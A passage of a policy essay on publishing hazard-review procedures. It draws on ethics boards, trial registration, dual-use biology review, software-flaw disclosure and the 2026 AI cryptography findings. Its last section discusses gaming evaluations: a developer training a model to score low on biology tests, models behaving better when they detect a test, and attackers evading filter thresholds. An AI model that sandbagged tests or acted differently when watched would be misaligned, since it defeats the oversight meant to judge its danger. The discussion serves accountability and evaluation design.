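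The boards may have had good reasons that they left out of the letters. But a researcher who doesn't know the reason for a demand cannot easily dispute it or apply it to the next study. Clapp and colleagues concluded that the boards' authority rested mainly on their position as gatekeepers.

Researchers who want to study ethics boards from the inside have trouble getting access. Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, and several colleagues asked to watch meetings and interview staff at 49 boards that review studies on behalf of every participating hospital. About 40% agreed to at least some of this, according to IRB Advisor's *More Research Needed Into How IRBs Operate and Make Decisions*. Close to 82% of the academic boards took part, compared with half of the government boards and 23% of the commercial ones. None of the largest commercial boards agreed.

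Some of the boards that declined cited confidentiality or a lack of time. Advarra, a large commercial board, told IRB Advisor that it considered research on boards important and had taken part in a federally funded study of them. Klitzman acknowledged that there was no evidence that any board was doing a poor job, but there was also no data on how the boards made decisions.

The refusals matter more because boards of this kind are reviewing more research. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, reported that independent boards, which are not part of any institution that conducts or sponsors research, reviewed 48% of research on certain experimental drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. The largest boards are accredited, but Klitzman says accreditors look at a board's process, not at how it evaluates risks. Anthropic's yearly outside check has a similar limit.

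### Publishing the plan before the results

Medical researchers are supposed to enter their plan for a clinical trial in a public register, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, before the trial begins. They state what they will measure and name a primary endpoint, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. The register keeps dated versions of each entry.

This makes it harder for researchers to measure many outcomes and then present whichever came out well as the purpose of the trial. If they test a useless drug on ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

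*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements from before and after trial registration became normal. A US government institute had funded all of them. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary endpoint, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. The trials' investigators had registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, and none of the earlier ones.

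Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which also fits the idea that registration made the difference. If the researchers had been free to pick an endpoint after seeing the results, almost half of the trials could have reported a success.

However, the later trials were all registered and the earlier ones were not, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one alternative, that later trials more often tested drugs against other active treatments, because the share that used a placebo barely changed (60% before, 64% after). They could not rule out improvements in ordinary heart care, which make it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. The funding institute had also become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin state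 that their study cannot show cause.

The dates in their table raise a further doubt. Twelve of the 25 later trials had started by 1996, a year before Congress passed the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov, so the researchers must have registered those trials there after starting them, though before publishing.

Registration also does little good if nobody compares the plan with the report. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, using the register entry when the pre-trial plan was not public. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that lets researchers change their endpoints if they declare and explain the change.

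The team found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials, or 87%. The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned primary endpoints and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 endpoints that the researchers had added without declaring them as new, an average of more than five per trial.

The 87% figure includes any breach of the standard, even a single missing secondary endpoint, and the team did not judge whether a breach affected a trial's conclusions. Five prominent journals over six weeks may not represent medicine as a whole. But outsiders could not have found these discrepancies without public plans.

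Checking a trial took between one and seven hours. The team then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, but took an average of 150 days.

Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* defended their practice by arguing that any interested reader could compare the documents. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* defended theirs by writing that planned endpoints can turn out to be wrong, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". That is a fair defense of changing a plan, but CONSORT already allows changes, and the complaint in the letters was only that the changes were not declared.

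Research teams replied to 20 of the 23 published letters. A companion paper, *COMPare: Qualitative analysis of researchers' responses* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), reports that nearly all of the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. The COMPare team was judging replies to its own criticism, so this count is not neutral. But the team posted its data for anyone to contest, and it knows of two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies it recorded.

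Heron's developer could publish a similar plan before its novice trial. In it, the developer would give the number of participants, name the share of steps completed as the main measure, and define how large a gap between the groups would count as meaningful help. The developer could leave out the exact tasks, since publishing those might let people prepare for the test. If the developer later reported a different measure on which Heron looked safer, a reader with both documents would notice. SB 53 does not require a plan for each test.

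Unlike drug researchers, who usually hope to find an effect, an AI developer hopes to find that its model gives little dangerous help. It could easily get that result by running a small or careless trial. A plan for testing Heron should therefore also say how hard the testers will try to draw out the model's abilities, and why forty novices are enough. The biologist could then raise the objection before the trial, when the developer could still recruit more people.

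### Biosafety committees put their minutes online

Biosafety committees have recently moved from releasing minutes on request to posting them. They work under guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, first issued in 1976. Under its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH expects institutions to post the minutes of every committee meeting held on or after June 1, 2025, as soon as the committee has approved them and the institution has made any allowable redactions. Minutes of earlier meetings remain available on request.

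NIH also said it would publish the name and role of every member of each active committee registered with it. It would include contact details for the chair, the biosafety officer and one other contact person.

Posting the minutes online lets a researcher compare many committees without contacting any of them. The public could already get the minutes by asking, but people rarely ask for a document unless they suspect a problem, and a request alerts the institution to their interest.

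Rockefeller University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes* lists four meetings, in July, October and December 2025 and January 2026. Virginia Tech's *Meeting Minutes Archive* lists one meeting a month from June to October 2025. Readers can see from these lists that both committees meet and roughly how often. Virginia Tech's entry for its October 14 meeting is dated December 2, which suggests that the public may wait about seven weeks for an account of a meeting. NIH's notice sets no deadline for committees to approve their minutes.

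The lists can't show whether either committee examines experiments carefully. A reader can learn that only from the minutes, and only if they give reasons. The notice sets no standard for how much the minutes should explain. Lynch complains that IRB minutes often meet the formal requirements without letting a reader reconstruct what the board discussed, and a committee could post minutes like that promptly and in full.

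Rockefeller reserves the right to redact its minutes. Unlike SB 53, the notice does not require institutions to explain what they removed.

No one seems to have published data on how many committees post their minutes on time, how much they redact, or whether anyone has threatened members since NIH began naming them. NIH's membership lists would make the first question easy to answer, because an outsider could go through the thousands of committees listed and check which institutions have posted nothing.

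The risk to members is harder to assess. Publishing their names makes it easier to hold them to account and check for conflicts of interest, but it also exposes them to harassment, and the notice makes no exception for members who fear it. An AI developer could reduce the risk by naming the executives who make the final decision and identifying other reviewers only by role and expertise.

### What carries over to AI developers

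The dated plan applies most directly, because Heron's novice trial resembles a clinical trial. But a developer's own website is a poor substitute for a public register because the developer can quietly edit it, so an outside body would need to hold the dated versions. Someone would also have to do the checking, and do it faster than the medical journals did, because a correction that took 150 days might come out after Heron's successor.

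Written reasons may matter even more for AI than for medicine. Catastrophes are rare, so a developer could make several careless decisions without visible harm, and its record would look as good as a careful rival's. Until something goes wrong, outsiders can judge a decision mainly by the reasons for it. Developers should record why they approved a release as well as why they refused one.

An institutional review board usually reviews a study that someone else has proposed, while an AI developer reviews its own product and loses money if it decides against release. This conflict of interest strengthens the case for letting outsiders see the developer's reasoning, but it also gives the developer a stronger motive to record little of it. Requiring the developer to publish its minutes would not by itself make them informative.

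Lynch's argument about consistency is weaker for AI. Thousands of boards review similar studies and can learn from one another's decisions. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and each reviews a few models a year, so a library of their past decisions would grow slowly.

Her reassurance about lawsuits may not apply to AI developers either, since a written objection like the biologist's could help California prove that a developer had misled the public. A developer's lawyers might therefore discourage reviewers from writing down their doubts. But a record showing that the executives considered the objection and had an answer to it would help the developer argue that it had acted in good faith.

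The information withheld also differs. An ethics board redacts its records mostly to protect privacy or commercial interests, which often matter less once a study is over. Heron's review record might explain which steps toward a biological weapon the model helps with most. That information could stay dangerous for years, so delaying publication would not solve the problem. Committees that review dual-use biology, meaning legitimate research that people could misuse to cause serious harm, are a closer parallel for that part of the record.

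## Withholding dangerous material while explaining the decision

A reviewer who keeps a dangerous method secret can still publish the rules, reasons or vote behind the decision. Governments, scientists and AI companies have tried several combinations of these, and in most cases they withheld more about the decision than the danger required.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams reported that they had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*. NIH had funded both teams. The US government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should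 print the papers in full.

In December 2011, NIH announced the board's unanimous recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board also wanted the scientists to add material on the goals of the work, its possible public health benefits, and their laboratories' safety and security measures.

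In January 2012, the board's members explained their decision in both journals, writing that full publication could do great harm and that this outweighed the benefits. But flu researchers and health officials in other countries might need the missing details, and the government had no system for sharing them only with these people. Export controls and freedom of information law both made such a system hard to design. In February, participants in a meeting at the World Health Organization favored eventually publishing everything, partly because they saw no quick way to set up restricted access.

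The board met again in private on March 29 and 30 to consider revised versions of the papers. This time it voted 18–0 to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12–6 to support publication of the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. The board said the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse. It also cited new evidence suggesting that knowing the specific mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and noted that countries cooperate on flu by sharing information freely. Fouchier had also made clear that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than many readers of the first draft had assumed. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted Fouchier an export license.

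Outsiders could therefore learn the question, both recommendations, the main reasons and the vote count. They could not see the confidential intelligence briefing or the unpublished data on flu cases that the board heard in March. They also learned little from the official account about why six members voted no.

Outsiders learned more when someone leaked a letter to the press. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, had written to NIH in April to complain that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". NIH disputed the charge, and outsiders without access to the meeting could not settle it. They could have judged it better if NIH had published the agenda, the list of speakers and a short statement from the minority, none of which would have helped anyone make a virus.

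The board had to take more care with its reasons, because fully explaining why one paper was more dangerous than the other could have pointed readers to the dangerous passages. It therefore kept its explanation general. A larger gap was that the government had not published, before the papers arrived, a test for when to withhold a result or a method for sharing withheld details. Without these, outsiders had trouble telling how much the board had changed its mind about the danger and how much it had given up on redaction because nobody could make it work.

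### How American institutions review dual-use research

On the day the March meeting began, the US government published its first policy on "dual-use research of concern", its term for the riskiest dual-use work in the life sciences. The policy told federal agencies to review the research they funded and identify such projects. A second policy, from 2014, extended this review to universities and other institutions that received federal money.

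Under the 2014 rules, a scientist first checked a project against two published lists. One named 15 agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The other described seven types of experimental effect, such as making an agent easier to spread or harder to treat. If the project involved a listed agent and might produce a listed effect, a committee at the scientist's institution decided whether it met the definition of dual-use research of concern.

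If it did, the committee weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a risk-reduction plan, which the funding agency had to approve. The plan could change the experiments, tighten laboratory security or specify how the scientists would communicate their results. The committee had to review the plan every year. Because this happened before or during the research, the scientists could discuss publication before they had a finished paper, which Fouchier and Kawaoka had not done.

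The lists were safe to publish because they named agents that any biologist already knew to be dangerous. They also let a scientist predict which projects would need review, but a dangerous project could fall outside them. An AI developer could write a similar list for research findings, with an entry such as "any method that defeats the safeguards of more than one company's models". The text that switches off Heron's filters would then go to reviewers automatically, whether or not the team that found it was worried.

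The policy did not require institutions to post their finished plans, whereas NIH now expects biosafety committees to post their minutes. A plan might describe the dangerous experiment in detail, so posting it would be riskier than posting the rules. An institution could still publish each year how many projects it reviewed, how many needed a plan, and what kinds of measures it imposed. At a small institution with a single flu laboratory, even the count might identify the project, though the laboratory's published grants would often have done so already.

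### The secret reviewers of enhanced pathogens

The most dangerous projects went to a separate review in Washington. In 2014 the government paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a framework usually called P3CO, for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". A funding agency such as NIH had to refer a proposal to HHS if the work could reasonably be expected to create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. A committee of federal officials then advised whether to fund the proposal.

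The framework set out eight criteria. Among other things, the committee had to find that the work was scientifically sound, that no safer method could answer the same question equally well, that the laboratory could do the work safely, and that the benefits justified the risks. But the department did not publish the reviewers' names or assessments, or announce each decision.

In February 2019 *Science* reported that the committee had approved two projects, Kawaoka's and Fouchier's, the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Tom Inglesby, who directs a center for health security at Johns Hopkins, objected in the *Washington Post* that the government had approved the work in secret. They wanted the government to publish the reviewers' reasoning, since the public would bear the risk of an accident.

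The department answered that the reviews contained proprietary information and details of competing grant applications. That is a fair reason to keep a proposal confidential when it might never be funded, because a rival could steal the idea. The reason is much weaker once the government has funded the project, since NIH then publishes a summary of the grant. The department could have published its assessment then, with any sensitive methods removed.

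GAO, the congressional auditor, examined the process in a January 2023 report. By then the department had reviewed only three projects in about five years. GAO recommended that it share more nonsensitive information with researchers, Congress and the public, including what expertise the reviewers had and how they applied the criteria. GAO also found that the rule for referring projects was too vague, because the department had not defined when a risk could be "reasonably anticipated". If a funding agency read the phrase narrowly, a risky project would never reach the committee, and people outside the process would not know it had been left out.

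The P3CO case is the clearest example of published criteria from which outsiders could learn little. Anyone could read that the benefits had to justify the risks, but outsiders needed to see at least one decision explained to know what the committee counted as a sufficient benefit. Some of the secrecy protected reviewers, who may face harassment or lobbying from applicants if their names are public. The department could have reduced that risk by withholding the names and publishing the committee's mix of expertise, which GAO asked for.

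### American policy since May 2025

In May 2024, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a single policy to combine the dual-use policies and P3CO and cover many more agents. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling the office to revise or replace it within 120 days.

The order also told agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful, at least until the new policy was ready. In June 2025 NIH asked its grantees to identify projects that might meet the definition. The 120 days ended in early September 2025 without a replacement policy, so anyone planning to cite or copy the American rules should check which version the funding agencies now enforce.

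The order calls for more openness than P3CO provided. It calls for independent oversight, audits and a public source of information about the covered research, including projects that the government has stopped, as far as the law allows. Information that would compromise national security or legitimate intellectual property is excluded. With such a register, the public would have learned about the two flu projects in 2018, but not necessarily why the committee approved them, because a list of projects gives only the outcomes of review.

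### Rules for keeping software flaws secret

When a US government agency discovers a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, the government can tell the maker, who can then fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on foreign targets. Officials make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests of the different agencies.

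The government kept the rules secret until the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued and obtained a redacted version. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack showed what was at stake when it disabled computers around the world through a Windows flaw. The National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly exploited that flaw for years before someone stole and leaked its tools. That November, the White House published a full charter for the process.

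The charter explains who decides and how. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to the NSA, which acts as the secretariat and notifies the other agencies. They have five business days to agree or object. If they can't settle the matter, a board with members from ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the CIA, tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government aims to tell the maker within seven business days. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, the board must reconsider every year.

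An annex lists what the members must consider. They ask how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw, how much damage an attacker could do and whether users would install a fix. They weigh this against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. They also consider what would happen to American companies and foreign relations if the government's knowledge of the flaw became public.

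The individual decisions stay secret because announcing that the government was concealing a flaw in a named product would prompt attackers to look for it. But the charter reveals no flaws. A rule that reviewers wrote before a discovery cannot contain information about it, which is the main reason a developer can usually publish a standing procedure at little or no extra risk, even when it must keep each case secret.

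Publishing such a rule can reveal information about the findings it withholds. Suppose Heron's developer announced that it would withhold a finding only if an amateur could use it to cause mass deaths within a year. Each time it withheld a finding, attackers would learn that the finding was that powerful and that easy to use. A developer can avoid this by naming the factors it will weigh, as the American charter does, without publishing an exact cutoff. But this makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the developer has followed its own rules.

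The charter of the US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process is hard to enforce from outside. It exempts some software flaws that the government obtained under agreements with foreign partners or private sellers, so an agency might be able to avoid the process by buying a flaw on terms that forbid disclosure. The public cannot tell how often this happens. The NSA runs the process's secretariat and is also one of the agencies with the most to gain from keeping flaws secret.

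Aggregate numbers help a little. Congress has required annual reports on the process since 2019. According to an unclassified report that became public in early 2025, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had considered in earlier years and kept. This suggests that the yearly reconsideration sometimes changes the result. But the public report did not include the number of flaws the government was still keeping, so readers couldn't tell whether the 39 were most of the flaws it had or a small fraction. A single total for all products wouldn't show attackers which products to target, though it might tell foreign governments something about the size of the American arsenal.

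### Protein data for approved researchers

The plan to redact the bird flu papers failed partly because nobody had a way to give the missing details to the right people. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, set up a way to share withheld details before they published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science* in October 2025.

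Companies that sell made-to-order DNA use screening software to catch orders for dangerous genetic material. Researchers tested whether AI tools that design proteins could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that the software would miss. They generated tens of thousands of designs on a computer, based on 72 proteins of concern, and ran them through four screening programs. They did not make any of the proteins. Some of the programs missed many of the designs.

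The team told the software's makers about the problem privately and worked with them on improvements before publishing. The upgraded programs caught an average of about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The paper explains the problem, the general method and the results, but omits the designs and some of the code.

Other scientists need that material to check the study or improve their own screening. The team sorted it into tiers by how dangerous it would be if misused. Scientists can apply for access to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva. Reviewers at IBBIS consider who the applicants are, where they work and what they want to do with the data, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use it. The team also gave IBBIS money to run the system over the long term, and agreed on how to release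 material that is no longer sensitive.

This arrangement kept the artifact from the public while letting outsiders learn how to request it and who would answer. Publishing the application process adds some risk, because an impostor can read what the reviewers look for and make up a work history to match. The reviewers can still check an applicant's identity and employer in ways they don't announce.

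A capable researcher without a university or company behind them may still struggle to qualify, and an applicant who receives a copy can pass it on even if the agreement forbids it. By Conjecture's arithmetic about secrets, the odds of a leak grow with every approval, even if each recipient is 99% reliable. If IBBIS published how many applications it receives and refuses, with the general reasons, outsiders could judge whether it is too strict or too lax.

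Heron's developer could use the same method for its novice trial. It could publish the number of participants, the scores and the biologist's objection. It could give the exact planning tasks only to approved biosecurity researchers, who could then tell the public whether the tasks were a fair test.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

AI companies faced the same problem in late 2026, on a much larger scale. On December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies named neither the companies nor the algorithms, and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, said such a warning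 from the NSA was quite rare.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries separately and that the weaknesses lay in the mathematics itself. Fixing such weaknesses takes much longer than updating flawed software, because users have to move to different algorithms. The companies planned to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. An attacker who learned the methods before then could have months to use them, so the companies had a strong case for secrecy.

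They disclosed the following about how they had handled the findings:

- They had been testing unreleased models, partly to find weaknesses early enough for defenders to act.
- They reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.
- They judged that the public faced no immediate threat and that the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, did not share the weaknesses.
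- They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and began strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop similar attacks.
- They decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

This tells the public what the companies did and part of the reason. Neither company said who made its decision, what criteria those people used, or whether anyone argued for saying more or less. The companies also gave no date or condition for publishing the methods. The reader can't tell whether the government only offered advice or asked the companies to stay silent.

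The official statements make responsibility hard to trace. The agencies said they had assessed the threat "in consultation with these technology companies", while the companies said they had consulted the government about disclosure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the center's chief technology officer referred journalists to the NSA when they asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

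The NSA's role makes the missing criteria more important. The agency protects American networks and also spies on foreign ones, so it might benefit if some weak cryptography stayed in use abroad. Nothing in the public statements suggests that this affected its advice, and the agency was urging people to replace the weak systems. But the Vulnerabilities Equities Process exists because the government has to balance these two interests, and the companies did not say whether the government had considered their findings under that process.

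### What the vague warnings cost

Anthropic had published a different cryptographic discovery on November 30, two days before the agencies' warning, so readers could not tell whether the warning referred to that discovery or to something worse. On December 3, Britain's cyber agency explained that the new discovery concerned other algorithms, already in use. The American agencies could have said so on December 2. Since officials made the information public a day later, leaving it out seems to have protected little.

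Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the rollout left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and cybersecurity shares soared. By December 5 a US official was assuring the public that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people did not need to hoard food. The government and the companies coordinated their statements that day to avoid a repeat of the confusion.

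More precise warnings also help attackers, because each algorithm that officials rule out leaves fewer to search. Practical advice can give clues too. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2 the NSA also published guidance, mainly for operators of the most sensitive government systems, telling them to remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used on the internet. An attacker looking for the secret weakness might start with those methods, whether or not it affects them. But defenders can't act on a warning that gives them no information, so officials have to accept some of this risk.

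These trade-offs concern the content of the finding, so they give the companies little reason to hide how they made the decision. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning that a chief executive approved the decision, that a particular committee advised on it, or that the company reconsiders its secrets every six months. Anthropic and OpenAI could have published such a procedure years earlier, since they already had staff who looked for cryptographic weaknesses. Even now they could describe it in general terms.

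Setting a date for releasing the methods is harder. If the companies promised to publish once a certain bank or network had switched to new algorithms, they would reveal who was vulnerable. Spies can also record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once they have a method, so publication could expose old secrets even after everyone had switched. The companies could instead promise to reconsider at regular intervals, as the government does with software flaws, and to announce each time whether they would keep the methods secret.

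The companies could also write down their evidence, reasons and objections now and publish a hash of the file, which is a short code that a computer calculates from it. If they released the file in several years, anyone could repeat the calculation and check that the code matched, which would show that the companies had not changed their account since. Until then, nobody could work out the contents from the code, provided the hash was well designed and the file included some random text. The companies would have to choose a hash that their own discoveries had not weakened.

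### The lattice results that Anthropic published

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a leading type of post-quantum cryptography based on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. One paper described a new way for a quantum computer to attack two of the new US standards. The other three supported the security of lattice systems. An internal version of Claude had found the results, and Anthropic released the papers in full, with proofs that a computer can check.

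On November 16, before publishing the papers, Anthropic sent the results to several outside experts in what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers. It found that the attack posed no practical danger to the standards, because attacking even their weakest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

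The discovery still mattered because, if engineers strengthened the standards by enlarging them in a certain way, the work required for the new attack would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, but did not know whether they would ever make it practical. It advised organizations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they could support and combine systems based on different mathematics.

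In this case, readers could check both the danger and the advice. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) relied on three independent researchers who confirmed the attack. People who doubted CIRG's estimate could read the same papers and make their own. The public had far less need to know who at Anthropic had approved publication, because it could see the evidence for the decision. When a company withholds the dangerous material, outsiders lose this check, so publishing its procedure and reasons becomes more important.

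Anthropic had made a similar choice in the summer, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper described one attack on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. Anthropic explained that neither attack currently affected systems in real use. Together with the December decision, this suggests a rule of publishing attacks unless they can already hurt someone. Anthropic may well follow that rule, but outsiders have had to guess it from three cases.

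Outsiders can check some attacks more easily than others. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the company could share the code for the HAWK attack and let anyone watch it recover secret keys in a few hours. The AES attack speeds up a calculation that would still take far too long to run, so readers need a proof. A computer can check the proof's logic, but a human expert often has to check that the formal statement matches the claim people care about. In the December case, the companies might have shown that their attack worked by breaking a challenge an outsider had set. But that would have revealed which algorithm they had broken, so a trusted expert would have had to watch in private.

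CIRG was an obvious candidate for private review because it advises on how to disclose a break, and its 21 members include well-known cryptographers from universities and industry. The companies did not mention the group in their December 5 statement. Private review by such experts can reassure the public only if people know who chose them and how free they were to disagree.

Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, announced CIRG's formation but said it was independent of the company, and its members serve in a personal capacity. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that the group's website had no information on how it picks the incidents it reviews, how it publishes its findings or whether it has any formal authority. The group was only days old at the time, and it soon published a clear assessment with its reasons. It could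 add a page on its procedure without revealing anything about anyone's cryptography.

The group also asked AI companies to share which systems they had tried to break, which had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Anthropic had already reported that it found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems that would run on ordinary computers. CIRG regarded this as meaningful evidence that one family of these systems is secure, but a failed attack is stronger evidence when a powerful model has worked on it for a month rather than an afternoon.

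If a company with a secret attack published a list of every system it had failed to break and left out one famous algorithm, readers would guess that it had broken that one. It could avoid this by listing only systems that people might adopt next, such as the post-quantum ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have already said that their secret discoveries do not affect those.

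## Publishing tests without making them easy to game

A common objection to publishing a review procedure is that it teaches people how to pass. Gaming a test means passing it without having the property it is meant to detect. For example, drivers who slow down only near speed cameras avoid fines just as drivers who slow down everywhere do, but they still speed on the rest of the road.

How serious this is for a hazard review depends on who would do the gaming and which details they would learn.

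### Who could game a hazard review

Suppose Heron's developer wants the model to stay below the biology threshold. It could train Heron to give poor answers to the planning tasks in the novice trial while leaving the model just as helpful with everything else a weapon-maker needs. The developer would need the exact tasks to do this, and knowing only the test method would help much less. It would know from the threshold how far the score has to fall.

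The developer wrote the test, so leaving the tasks out of the system card would not stop Heron's own team from training on them. Secrecy prevents this kind of gaming only if someone else, such as a private-access reviewer, holds the tasks and keeps them from the developer. Publishing the tasks would still spoil them for later use, since developers train models on text from the web and Heron's successor might learn the answers by accident. Some models can also tell a test from ordinary use and behave better during the test, so a result can mislead even when nobody at the developer cheats.

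Employees may use published criteria and referral thresholds to game a review and get their own project approved. For example, if a finding goes to reviewers only when it defeats more than one company's safeguards, the team that found the text that switches off Heron's filters could avoid a review by never trying it on a rival's model. A checklist of what reviewers look for could also help a team write a confident memo that covers every point with little evidence.

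Staff can usually read the internal rules, so hiding them from the public does little to stop staff from gaming them. The developer could have reviewers examine a random sample of the projects that teams did not refer for review, and ask for raw data along with the memo.

Publication does tell outsiders who want to misuse Heron something new. If the developer suspends any customer who triggers the filters five times in a day, an attacker who knows this can stop at four and come back the next day. The same attacker gains almost nothing from reading that the filters cover biological weapons, since they would learn that from their first blocked question.

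| Detail | Help to a developer tuning its model | Help to staff seeking approval | Help to outsiders evading safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Little | Shows which points a submission must cover | Little |
| Thresholds | Shows how far a score must fall | Shows how to keep a project just outside review | Little |
| Test method | Some, if it trains for that type of test | Some, if they can choose easy conditions | Little |
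| Exact test items | A great deal | Little, unless they run the test | Some, as a ready-made list of dangerous questions |
| Detection settings | Little | Little | A great deal |

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. Officials had tried to steer the economy by controlling the amount of money in it, but the relationship they relied on then became less dependable. People now apply "Goodhart's law" far beyond economics, usually to mean that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

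Nobody can safely test whether Heron would help someone build a weapon, so the testers in the novice trial count completed planning steps instead. That count is a reasonable guide to the danger as long as nobody tries to lower it for its own sake. If the developer trains Heron on the trial's twenty tasks, the count will fall while the danger stays the same.

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, which is weaker when the measure closely follows what people care about. If the tasks are new each time and cover the whole route to a weapon, the easiest way to lower the count may be to make Heron less helpful to weapon-makers in general. Trying to lower the count would then also make the model safer.

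### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

Cipher designers have long followed a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set out in 1883. He argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures a full description of it. Only the key, a short piece of information that the users choose, should need to be secret. An army can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a whole system takes years. A design that many experts have tried to break also deserves more trust than one that only its inventors have seen.

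This suggests publishing how a hazard review works and keeping a small, replaceable part of it secret. But most safeguards have nothing like a cipher's key, because their design is largely what has to stay secret. A modern cipher may have 2^128 possible keys, so an attacker who knows the design still has no practical way to find the right one. Heron's filters might rely on a few hundred patterns, and an attacker who learned them could rephrase a question to avoid them all.

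Replacing the secret can also be slow. Experts may need months to write a new set of good biology tasks, whereas a new key can be generated almost instantly. Kerckhoffs's principle is still useful for comparing secrets. A developer should prefer to rely on secrets it can change quickly after a leak, and should be suspicious of any safeguard that would fail permanently if one employee described it to an outsider.

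### When gaming justifies secrecy

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that companies and governments invoke gaming much more often than the facts justify. Their subject is software that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or parole. Such software relies on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what the decision-maker really wants to know. They conclude that disclosure seriously increases the threat of harmful gaming only if it meets four conditions:

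1. The proxy is only loosely tied to what the decision-maker cares about.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change about themselves.
3. Changing it is worth the cost.
4. The change makes people look better without making them more deserving.

An employer can safely reveal that it prefers tall applicants for a job stocking shelves, because nobody can grow taller to get the job. Short applicants could then dispute whether height matters. If a lender reveals that it rewards paying debts on time, it may get more customers who pay on time, which is what it wanted.

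A software company that screens applicants by which computer magazines they read has more reason to keep its test secret, since anyone can buy a subscription. But Cofone and Strandburg point out that the company could switch to a better proxy, such as grades in programming courses, and publish that. A decision-maker that insists on secrecy may therefore be protecting a bad test.

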